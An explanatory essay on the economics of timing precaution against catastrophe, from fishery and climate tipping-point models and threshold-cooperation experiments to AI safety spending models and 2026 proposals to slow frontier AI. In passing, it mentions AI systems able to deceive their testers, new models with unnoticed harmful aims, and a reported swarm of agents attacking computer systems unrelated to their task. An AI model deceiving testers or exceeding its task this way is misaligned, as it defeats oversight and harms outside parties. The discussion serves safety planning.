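Economists who study fisheries and pollution also ask how much people should give up today because of a catastrophe that might happen later. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) traces this work to a 1976 model by the economist Maureen Cropper, in which more pollution raises the chance of crossing an unknown threshold, after which everything is worthless. Clarke and Reed applied similar reasoning to pollution in 1994, and Tsur and Zemel to global warming in 1996. These models led to no general conclusion about whether the threat should make people more careful.

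The first case is a danger that nobody can influence. A catastrophe that would destroy everything has a hazard rate of λ per year, and the ordinary discount rate is r. A benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) today if it arrives, and it arrives with probability e^(−λt). Its expected value today is therefore e^(−(r+λ)t), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. If r is 3% and λ is 2%, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.05, or 20, instead of the 33 it would be worth without the hazard. A fishing community facing such a danger should leave fewer fish in the sea, just as a person who expects to die young might save less for retirement.

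Now suppose that a larger fish stock makes the catastrophe less likely. Leaving one more tonne in the sea exposes that tonne to destruction, at an expected loss of λ tonnes a year. But it also lowers the hazard by some amount δ, and that protects the whole fishery. If the fishery is worth V tonnes of fish, the gain is δV tonnes a year. The danger is therefore a reason to save more if

δV > λ,

and a reason to save less otherwise. With a hazard of 5% a year and a fishery worth 100 tonnes, each tonne saved has to lower the yearly hazard by more than 0.05 percentage points.

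Polasky and colleagues also considered a milder change, in which the fish survive but reproduce more slowly afterwards. If nobody can influence the risk of this change, it doesn't affect the best stock size. Uncaught fish keep their price and can still be caught after the change, so there is nothing to gain by catching them sooner. If a larger stock lowers the risk, the best policy is always more cautious.

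The next table applies their equations to their example growth curves, using a 5% discount rate. Full stock means the number of fish the sea would hold if nobody fished.

| Yearly danger | Effect of the catastrophe | Best stock, as a share of full stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.5% |
| 5%, whatever anyone does | Kills all the fish | 45.0% |
| 5%, whatever anyone does | Slows their growth | 47.5% |
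| From 5.5% with no fish to 4.5% with a full stock | Kills all the fish | 46.2% |
| From 10% with no fish to zero with a full stock | Kills all the fish | 58.7% |
| From 10% with no fish to zero with a full stock | Slows their growth | 50.3% |

In the fourth row, people can influence the danger, but so weakly that they should still fish slightly more than if there were no danger. How much they should fish depends less on whether they can influence the danger than on how much each unit of restraint reduces it.

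These results have exceptions. Polasky and colleagues assume that people care only about the total discounted value of the catch, so an uneven catch is no worse than a steady one of the same value. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) reviews later models that drop this assumption. In several of them, caution is still often best, but heavier fishing can be best if people don't mind large swings in the catch. Brozovic and Schlenker found that as uncertainty about a threshold grows, the best level of precaution rises and then falls. When random shocks are very large, precaution costs a lot and hardly changes the chance of crossing the threshold.

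Lakes that can recover are another exception. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock found that the best policy for these lakes would typically let them collapse from time to time and then restore them. That may be sensible if restoration is affordable and the manager understands the lake, but it would be a terrible policy for a danger that can happen only once.

### What tipping points do to the carbon price

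Climate economists have estimated the value of precaution. In their models, the best carbon tax equals the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including any increase in the chance of crossing a tipping point. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) added tipping points to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They assumed that the threshold was equally likely to lie at any temperature between the 2005 level and 4.27°C above the 1900 level.

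They studied two kinds of tipping point separately. One makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, for example because thawing permafrost releases methane. The other weakens the oceans, soils and forests that absorb carbon dioxide. The table compares the strongest version of each with a case that has no tipping point. The last column shows the chance that warming crosses the threshold before it peaks, calculated from their assumption about the threshold.

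| Tipping point in the model | Best tax in 2015, per tonne of CO2 | Peak warming | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About $10 | 3.3°C | 73%, if a threshold exists after all |
| More sensitive climate | $13.50 | 2.8°C | 58% |
| Weaker absorption of carbon dioxide | $14 | 3.0°C | 64% |

The possibility of a severe tipping point raises the first tax by 35–40%, a substantial but not drastic increase. Even then, the best policy in the model leaves a better than even chance of crossing the threshold. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) compared policies that maximise welfare with policies designed to be sustainable or safe. They found, more generally, that meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting another.

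Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published version of the study, emphasises that the tax also rises proportionally more later in the century than at the start. For the more sensitive climate, the largest proportional increase comes shortly after 2100. If the climate tips while there is still little carbon dioxide in the air, governments can respond by cutting emissions sharply, but they can't quickly remove the carbon dioxide that is already there if it tips later. Weaker absorption has its largest effect shortly after 2050, because it does a lot of damage even if it happens early. Both results favour planning for much stronger action later over doing most of the work now.

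A tipping point changes the carbon tax in two ways. One more tonne of emissions raises the chance of crossing, and it may do more or less harm after the crossing than before. If it does less, the case for precaution can be weaker. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted government that expects its lenders to forgive part of its debt in a crisis. Borrowing more brings the crisis closer, but the government expects to repay only part of what it borrows.

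People also learn as the climate warms without tipping, because in the model any temperature the world has reached safely must be below the threshold. At the start, the chance of crossing the threshold before 3.3°C is 73%. If the world reaches 3°C safely, that chance falls to 24%. Wiskich finds in another climate model that such good news lowers the best tax. But each further step gets riskier, because the threshold must be somewhere in the shrinking range that is left. The chance that another tenth of a degree of warming crosses the threshold rises from 3% when the world is at 1°C to 8% when it is at 3°C.

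Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, give more attention to uncertainty about the economy. When they allow only for unpredictable growth, they put the harm from emissions in 2005 at $59 to $99 per ton of carbon ($16 to $27 per ton of carbon dioxide), depending on people's attitudes to risk. The harm per ton also becomes much less predictable over time. In their main case, the median for 2100 is $286 per ton of carbon, but there is a 10% chance that the harm exceeds $700.

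They also conclude that damage from tipping points deserves a much lower discount rate than ordinary damage from warming. Ordinary damage grows with the economy, so it is largest when people are rich and can best afford it. A tipping point does permanent damage that depends little on how well the economy is doing. A lower rate gives distant damage much more weight. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $20 today at 4% and $138 at 2%. Cai, Judd and Lontzek's *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change* (2013), an earlier version of the work, found that carbon taxes were much higher in models that allow for uncertain tipping events than in models without uncertainty.

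The result from Cai and colleagues is consistent with the earlier result that a hazard raises the discount rate. The hazard is a reason to care less about benefits that people receive only if the catastrophe hasn't happened, but it isn't a reason to care less about the damage that the catastrophe causes, which is what Cai and colleagues consider.

*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined estimates for eight tipping points, including the thawing of permafrost and the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Together, they raise the estimated cost of a ton of emissions by at least 25%, according to Inside Climate News' *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*. That is somewhat less than Lemoine and Traeger's figure for a single severe tipping point. All these estimates depend on guesses about how likely tipping is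 and how much damage it does, so their rough agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

A single planner can adopt the best policy, but countries and companies have to agree on one, and each would like the others to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects this problem. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15.

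The average threshold was always 150 chips. Some groups knew the exact number. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range, and a computer picked it after they had paid.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
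| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Self-interest explains where cooperation broke down. If the range is W chips wide, one more chip raises the chance of success by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying it is profitable only if W is below 15.8. That is true of the range from 145 to 155 but not of the range from 140 to 160. Even with the widest range, everybody would have done better if all of them had spent their whole €11, because they would have got €10 back and avoided losing €15. But each player did better still by letting the others pay for the chips.

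*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty about the threshold generally did harm. Barrett explains in a theoretical paper that a known catastrophe can sustain an agreement without any other penalty. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe will be seems to matter much less than uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg report that it had no effect on cooperation in earlier research.

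If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, a warning that reduces it might restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups paid that amount. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% paid $120. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of these paid $120. A vaguer warning, that it was between $84 and $156, raised the share only to 40%. There were ten groups of each kind, so even the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

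Groups found it harder to act on bad news. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a larger experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that they would have to pay about 150 tokens instead of about 100. Only 28% of groups reached 150 after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one. Groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start did about as well, at 28%. The rules limited each group to 100 tokens in the second half, so a group that had paid 50 by halfway had to pay the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150.

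Knowing the threshold didn't guarantee success either. All 25 groups met a known threshold that required half of their money, but only 64% met one that required three quarters. Uncertainty also did less harm at the lower threshold, where 80% of the groups told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 still paid 100. So uncertainty doesn't always cause the breakdown seen in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and the outcome also depends on how much each player has to give up.

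*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action or to serve as goals. The experiments partly support this, but Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research in which people contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none. An uncertain threshold may therefore still be better than no threshold, even if it is a poor target.

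### Which assumptions fit AI?

None of these models was built for AI, although Polasky and colleagues say theirs fits any case where managers' actions change the probability of a shift. Their discounting result applies most directly to AI. The earlier rule, that waiting is worthwhile only if safety work becomes more than e^H times as productive, comes from the same reasoning, because money kept for later helps only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

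But saving works differently for a safety funder, because fish left in the sea are both savings and protection, while money left in a bank protects nobody. If the funder can reduce a danger, it has a reason to spend on doing so. If it can't, it has a reason to stop saving and spend on whatever is still useful, such as helping people recover afterwards. Both are reasons to spend earlier, though safety research could improve fast enough to make waiting better.

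An AI company is more like the fishing community, because it can lower the danger by holding back. The condition δV > λ then suggests why companies might race. A company that thinks its rivals will cause a catastrophe whatever it does will expect little protection from its own restraint, and may take its profits while it can. An agreement that binds all the companies raises δ, because when one company holds back, the others do too.

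Some AI dangers are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and website owners can patch a flaw such as the one in PHP. Those cases resemble a lake that can be restored at some cost. An open-weight model is closer to the lake that stays murky even with no inflow, because nobody can recall the model once people have copied it. The argument that prevention is cheaper than cure is therefore much stronger for an open-weight release than for a release the company can reverse.

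The climate models also assume that a temperature is safe once the world has reached it without tipping. This assumption is much less plausible for AI capability. An AI model that does no harm while one company controls it may become dangerous when others can download an equally capable one, or when somebody finds a better way to use it. A year without harm at some level of capability is therefore evidence that the level is safe under that year's conditions, but not that it will remain safe as conditions change.

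Ecologists can compare many lakes, and epidemiologists have records of many outbreaks, but AI is being developed for the first time. However, AI researchers can train hundreds of small models and run thousands of trials on a large one, which nobody can do with the Earth's climate. They can learn a lot this way about how models behave, but less about how the world will respond to them.

Critical slowing down applies poorly to AI capability because it describes how a system returns to a steady state after a disturbance, and AI capability has no steady state. A run of models slightly above or below a rising trend doesn't show how close a tipping point is. The method might suit something more stable, such as the time an organisation takes to restore normal service after each cyberattack.

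The timescales differ even more. Lemoine and Traeger's tax can rise over a century because temperatures rise slowly and governments have decades to adjust it. A safety funder may have only a year or two, and some protections take that long to build. The epidemic is probably the better comparison for a danger that doubles every few months, but only if the danger costs more to control as it grows. Removing a malicious program from ten computers is easier than removing it from ten thousand, but inventing a reliable way to monitor AI may cost about the same whenever it happens.

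Companies might cooperate even though nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, because they could lose far more than the players in the experiments. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation is worthwhile is proportional to the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation would be worthwhile with a range of up to 158 chips, enough to cover the widest range they tested. A company that believed a catastrophe would destroy it would therefore have a strong reason to hold back despite great uncertainty. However, the students in the experiments all knew that a threshold existed, which companies disagree about in the case of AI.

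OpenAI's proposal that developers stop at an agreed limit would replace an unknown threshold with a known one. But a company that crosses an agreed limit suffers no immediate damage, so developers would lack the fear that made the successful groups cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties in such cases, and cite the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to make countries protect the ozone layer.

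## When is safety work cheaper early, and when later?

The benefits of training a researcher last for decades, while the benefits of testing a particular model last only as long as people use it. So a funder who has decided to act early still has to choose which work to fund first.

### What gains from an early start

The main reason to wait is that people see distant problems poorly, as Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.) Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.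 Money can also grow at the few percent a year he expected from a bank or the stock market, so it would buy about twice as much work after two or three decades.

Other work is worth more early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if somebody corrects it sooner, and a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruitment compounds because recruits find more recruits. Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in order. If a method needs five discoveries, each building on the last and taking six months, it will take two and a half years however much money arrives in the final year. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

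He concluded that people should first set directions, train and recruit, and leave most direct research until later. He allowed some early research to find out which risks were real and to give the field academic credibility. But he assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, and about a one-in-five chance that it would arrive within five years.

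### Preparing for the early dangers

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that leaving direct research until later neglects dangers that arrive soon. Many people will have a chance to work on dangers that arrive in 50 years, but only people alive now can prepare for the early ones. If AI comes early, the total amount of safety work will be small, so each extra piece will matter more.

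His calculation assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose the work needed is equally likely to be 1–10 researcher-years, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000. Each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so one more researcher-year raises that chance ten times as much after 100 researcher-years of work as after 1,000.

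Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work on the early problem was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates a unit of direct work was worth about three times as much on the early problem as on the later one.

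He then tried the opposite extreme, in which work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and a 1% increase now leaves the total 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this measure, the later problem was about 1.5 times as good a target.

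The two results are fairly consistent. Direct research should mostly prepare for early AI, while recruitment and training should mostly prepare for late AI. But the numbers are very uncertain. The first calculation gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate for every factor and about 150 with the highest.

They are also out of date. Early arrival no longer looks very unlikely, and more people now prepare for it. Ord thinks that governments and universities still prepare too little for early AI, but that people who already work on AI safety may be giving it too much weight. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best project would take five to ten years to have its effect, it remains their best project about half the time after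 they allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

The answer may differ for funders and researchers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the shorter timelines, where skilled people are scarce. Money goes further on medium timelines, because new organisations have time to grow and funders may be able to pay for AIs to do the research. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for thousands of copies without finding and training thousands of people.

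### Three ways to spend $21 million

Suppose a funder has $21 million to spend over three years. Spending x million dollars in the first year buys √x units of protection, so four times the money buys only twice as much. Better knowledge and tools mean that the same spending buys 50% more protection each year than the year before, and protection doesn't wear out. When the danger arrives, it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if there is no protection, and every four units of protection halve that chance.

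If progress is gradual, everybody can see that the danger will arrive at the end of the third year. If there is a jump, the danger is equally likely to arrive at the end of the first, second or third year, and nobody knows which.

| Budget | Spending by year, $ million | Protection after 1, 2 and 3 years | Risk under gradual progress | Risk under a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16, 4, 1 | 4.0, 7.0, 9.3 | 10.1% | 16.6% |
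| Even | 7, 7, 7 | 2.6, 6.6, 12.6 | 5.7% | 17.7% |
| Late | 1, 4, 16 | 1.0, 4.0, 13.0 | 5.3% | 24.1% |

The late budget is slightly better than the other two if progress is gradual. Later work is more productive, but most of that advantage disappears because the funder tries to do so much of it in one year. If there is a jump, the late budget is by far the worst because it leaves people almost unprotected for two years. The even budget is close to the best in both cases, and it is the best of the three overall when the chance of a jump is between about 6% and 80%.

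The jump case is more harmful partly because the danger arrives sooner on average and partly because the funder doesn't know when it will arrive. A funder who knew it would arrive at the end of the second year could reduce the risk to 12% by spending about $6.5 million in the first year and $14.5 million in the second. The early budget, set without that knowledge, leaves a risk of 16.6%, so a funder should be willing to pay something for a better forecast.

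Lead time can reverse the ranking even without a jump. If protection takes a year to start working, money spent in the third year comes too late to reduce the risk. The early budget is then best under gradual progress as well, with a risk of 14.9%, compared with 15.9% for the even budget and 25% for the late one. With a jump, the risks are 30%, 32.5% and 39%, in the same order.

The example favours early spending by assuming that nothing the funder buys becomes obsolete. But it also assumes that early work doesn't train anyone or make later work cheaper, and the early budget would look better if it did.

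### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, made a much larger version of this calculation for a single funder who controls all the charitable money meant for AI safety. Without its optional features, the model has three parts:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

chance of success = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

The first line describes the funder's money M, which grows at a rate r and shrinks by the amount x spent each year. In the second line, spending adds to the stock of research R, with an exponent η below 1 because returns diminish. The third line averages the chance of success over all the dates on which AGI might arrive, where p(t) is the probability density of its arriving at time t. For any given date, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve with steepness l. It is low when there is little research,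 passes 50% when research reaches R₀, and then levels off.

The full model adds a second stock, influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Money in 2022 | $4 billion |
| Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% over ten years |
| Exponent η for research | 0.3 |
| Exponent η for influence | 0.2 |
| Research that becomes useless each year | About 3% |
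| Influence lost each year | Half every 2.8 years |
| Discount for other disasters and surprises | 2% a year |

The exponent of 0.3 is a strong reason to spread research spending over many years. Spending $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year (10 × 10^0.3 compared with 100^0.3). But the rapid loss of influence is a reason to buy influence later, because influence bought ten years before it is needed will mostly be gone by then.

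A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success. The next table gives the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with the best schedule's improvement over spending a constant 4% a year in brackets.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
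| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was no more than 3%. The paper's figures for the hard cases vary by a few percentage points between passages.

The hard row has both the highest rate and the lowest because of the S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, a little more research hardly changes anything, and the large gains come only in the steep middle. A funder with plenty of time can save until it has enough money to reach the middle, but there is no time to save if AGI is likely by 2030.

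The size of the budget matters for the same reason. With ten times the money, the funder should spend a much larger share of it immediately, and the chance of success rises from 32% to 67%. With a tenth of the money, it should save a larger share, and the chance falls to 9%.

Cook wrote that he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he added a test that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. In that test, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This result, probably the most useful in the paper, supports spending faster than funders did in 2022, but it gives little support to a rate of 35% for anyone who isn't confident that AGI is near.

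An earlier and simpler model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also favours faster spending when AGI is closer, but its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when the median arrival date is only ten years away. One large difference is that unspent money becomes worthless once AGI arrives in Cook and Corlouer's model, while in the earlier model people can still do good with it. Without that assumption, the best plan in the earlier model was to spend much more each decade, and sometimes the whole budget at once. A funder with other good causes to support should therefore lean towards the lower rates.

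Readers raised more basic objections. One thought the approach largely right for somebody who controls the whole AI safety budget, but wasn't sure that real funding is close enough to that. If several funders respond to each other and to AI companies, the problem becomes a game, and one with this many features is quickly too hard to solve. The same reader found a mistake in the part of the model that covers last-minute spending. Cook said the mistake did not affect the main results because they leave that part out. Another reader suspected that very fast spending would do harm by giving the field a reputation for waste, whereas in the model an extra dollar always does at least a little good.

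Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research funded by others. They also accounted for AI that helps with safety research only through a crude adjustment. That simplification was reasonable in 2022, but such help may now be the best argument for waiting.

Cook and Corlouer's dates have held up better than their budget. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, so 2030 was their early scenario. By March 2026, according to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for forecasting early AI, had a median of 2030 for systems at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Ord's median of 2038 is close to Cook and Corlouer's middle scenario. But their spending rates don't carry over directly, because a median of 2030 left eight years to build up research in 2022 and leaves about half that at the end of 2026.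 The best rate should therefore be higher now, if there is still useful work to fund.

The $4 billion came from a rough estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32 billion in total. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, halving the starting money cut the chance of success from 32% to 22%.

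The shortage of money may be over. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money effectively in time. In that case, the number of people and organisations able to use the money is a more useful target than the share of capital to spend each year. Expanding that number takes years, so even a funder that plans to do most of its spending late should start on this early.

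### Safety tax curves

In the models so far, danger arrives once. It may instead rise and fall as AI improves, and so may the cost of controlling it. A safety tax is the extra cost of building and using an AI system safely instead of carelessly. The tax on weak AI is low because weak AI can't do much harm. It could peak when systems are capable enough to deceive their testers but nobody has a cheap way to check them. It might fall later if trustworthy AI can do most of the checking. Nobody has measured how the tax changes as AI improves, and it might keep rising.

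Suppose AI advances one level of capability a year, and the tax is $10 million at the first level, $30 million at the second, $100 million at the third, $40 million at the fourth and $10 million at the fifth. The total is $190 million, and more than half of it falls in the third year, so a funder should spend modestly at first and save for that year.

Suppose AI jumps at the start of the second year. If it goes from the first level to the fourth, it skips the $100 million peak, and the funder needs $40 million that year instead of $30 million. If it goes only to the third level, the funder needs the $100 million a year early. So a warning of a jump could be a reason to spend much less in total or to bring most of the spending forward, depending on where the jump ends.

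A funder who can't tell how long the jump will be must be able to pay for the peak by the second year. If protection works immediately, having the money saved is enough. If protection takes a year to build, the funder has to pay in the first year, knowing that most of the work would be unnecessary if the jump turned out to be longer.

Skipping the peak may also save less than it seems. The tax probably falls after the peak partly because people have learned from systems at the peak. If half the fall from $100 million to $40 million comes from that experience, a company that jumps over the third level will pay $70 million at the fourth.

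The hazard rate can also rise and then fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that if danger depends only on the level of technology, a jump removes the risk that people would have faced at the levels it skips. A level with a hazard of 1% a month adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard if it lasts a year, 0.06 if it lasts six months, and nothing if a jump skips it. The hazard may be higher just after the jump than just before it, but people would have had to pass through the new level anyway.

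### Why richer societies buy more safety

That argument for speed works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it settles at any level above zero, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, at any speed. Economists have found that the hazard might fall because safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. A second car adds less to a rich person's life than a first car adds to a poor person's, and the rich person has more to lose by dying.

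Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, and they use a standard value for how quickly this happens. They set their model so that a year of life today is worth about four times a person's annual consumption. If consumption doubled, the same formula would make a year of life worth about 6.5 times the new annual consumption, so people would give up a larger share of their income to avoid the same risk.

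Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies this reasoning to AI with a short formula. If s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, then at the best level of spending

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is just under 2% of income. In Jones's main case, which models the effect of spending in more detail and counts only people alive today, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

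The best amount to spend depends heavily on the inputs. Across ten million random combinations, it averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the March 2025 version, Jones concludes only that the model can justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios.

The model assumes a single date for the danger and a constant yearly budget until then, so it can't directly compare early and late spending. But Jones did vary the date, and the best yearly share of national income is 16.9% if the danger is five years away, 15.8% at ten years and 10.2% at twenty. These budgets total about 0.8, 1.6 and 2 years of national income. A society with less time should spend more each year but less in total, because each further cut people take in the same year hurts more than the last.

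### When faster progress lowers the total risk

In Jones's 2016 growth model, safety and ordinary technology compete for the same inventors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in that model is less valuable than safety but not harmful in itself. In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, other things being equal. Aschenbrenner (2020) nevertheless finds that faster growth can improve humanity's chances in the long run. People may be living in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy them but without the wealth that would make them willing to pay for enough safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but gets them through this period sooner.

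In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner reduces the hazard faster than new technology raises it. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting only if the value of an extra dollar falls quickly enough as people get richer, and if holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety can reduce the hazard.

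In their example, the hazard is 0.1% a year now and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. A jump worth ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself carried a one-off risk of just over 1%, the gain would disappear.

The risk from a jump depends on the kind of danger. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level, and it includes most of the danger from criminals using a model already in circulation. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level. Most of the danger that a new model has harmful aims nobody noticed is of this kind. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk therefore halves when ζ is 0 (pure state risk), stays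 the same when ζ is 1, and doubles when ζ is 2.

A value above 1 seems plausible for step risk in AI. An outside investigation of a company can take months, so if new models arrive twice as fast, each model gets less scrutiny and mistakes become more likely at every step.

Their result also applies only when safety technology speeds up along with everything else. They give a counterexample in which safety improves at the same pace however fast dangerous technology advances. If dangerous technology advances slowly, the hazard shrinks fast enough for people to have a chance of surviving forever, but if it advances faster, the hazard shrinks too slowly and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. An AI company that doubles its speed while outside testers, laws and security work continue at their old pace looks more like the counterexample than the main model.

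In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the point more carefully. Some rate of progress minimises the total risk, and that rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below it, faster progress makes people both richer and safer, while above it, they have to choose between wealth and safety. The paper is therefore a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it doesn't establish whether AI progress in 2026 is above or below the safest speed.

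The timescale is also a problem. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's post about an early draft, asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. At 2% growth, people become only about 8% richer in four years, which raises the value of a year of life from 4.0 to about 4.2 times yearly consumption. Ordinary growth won't make societies much more willing to pay for safety before 2030. AI might make them rich faster, but dangerous systems could arrive before that happens.

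The planner in these models also cares about everybody's safety, whereas AI companies compete with each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that affect how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. A richer public may want more safety but not get it unless governments or agreements between companies lead to more spending on it.

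## How should safety work be timed while AI speeds up its own development?

The models in the last section mostly take the pace of AI as given and deal with when to spend money on safety. AI companies can also slow down and use the extra time for safety work. When AI speeds up its own development, the timing of a slowdown matters a great deal, because a month near the end of the process may bring far more progress than a month at the start.

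### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international agreements, according to IFP, a think tank. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. He was also worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

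Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying such weak models for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the intended uses of that time as better-run operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

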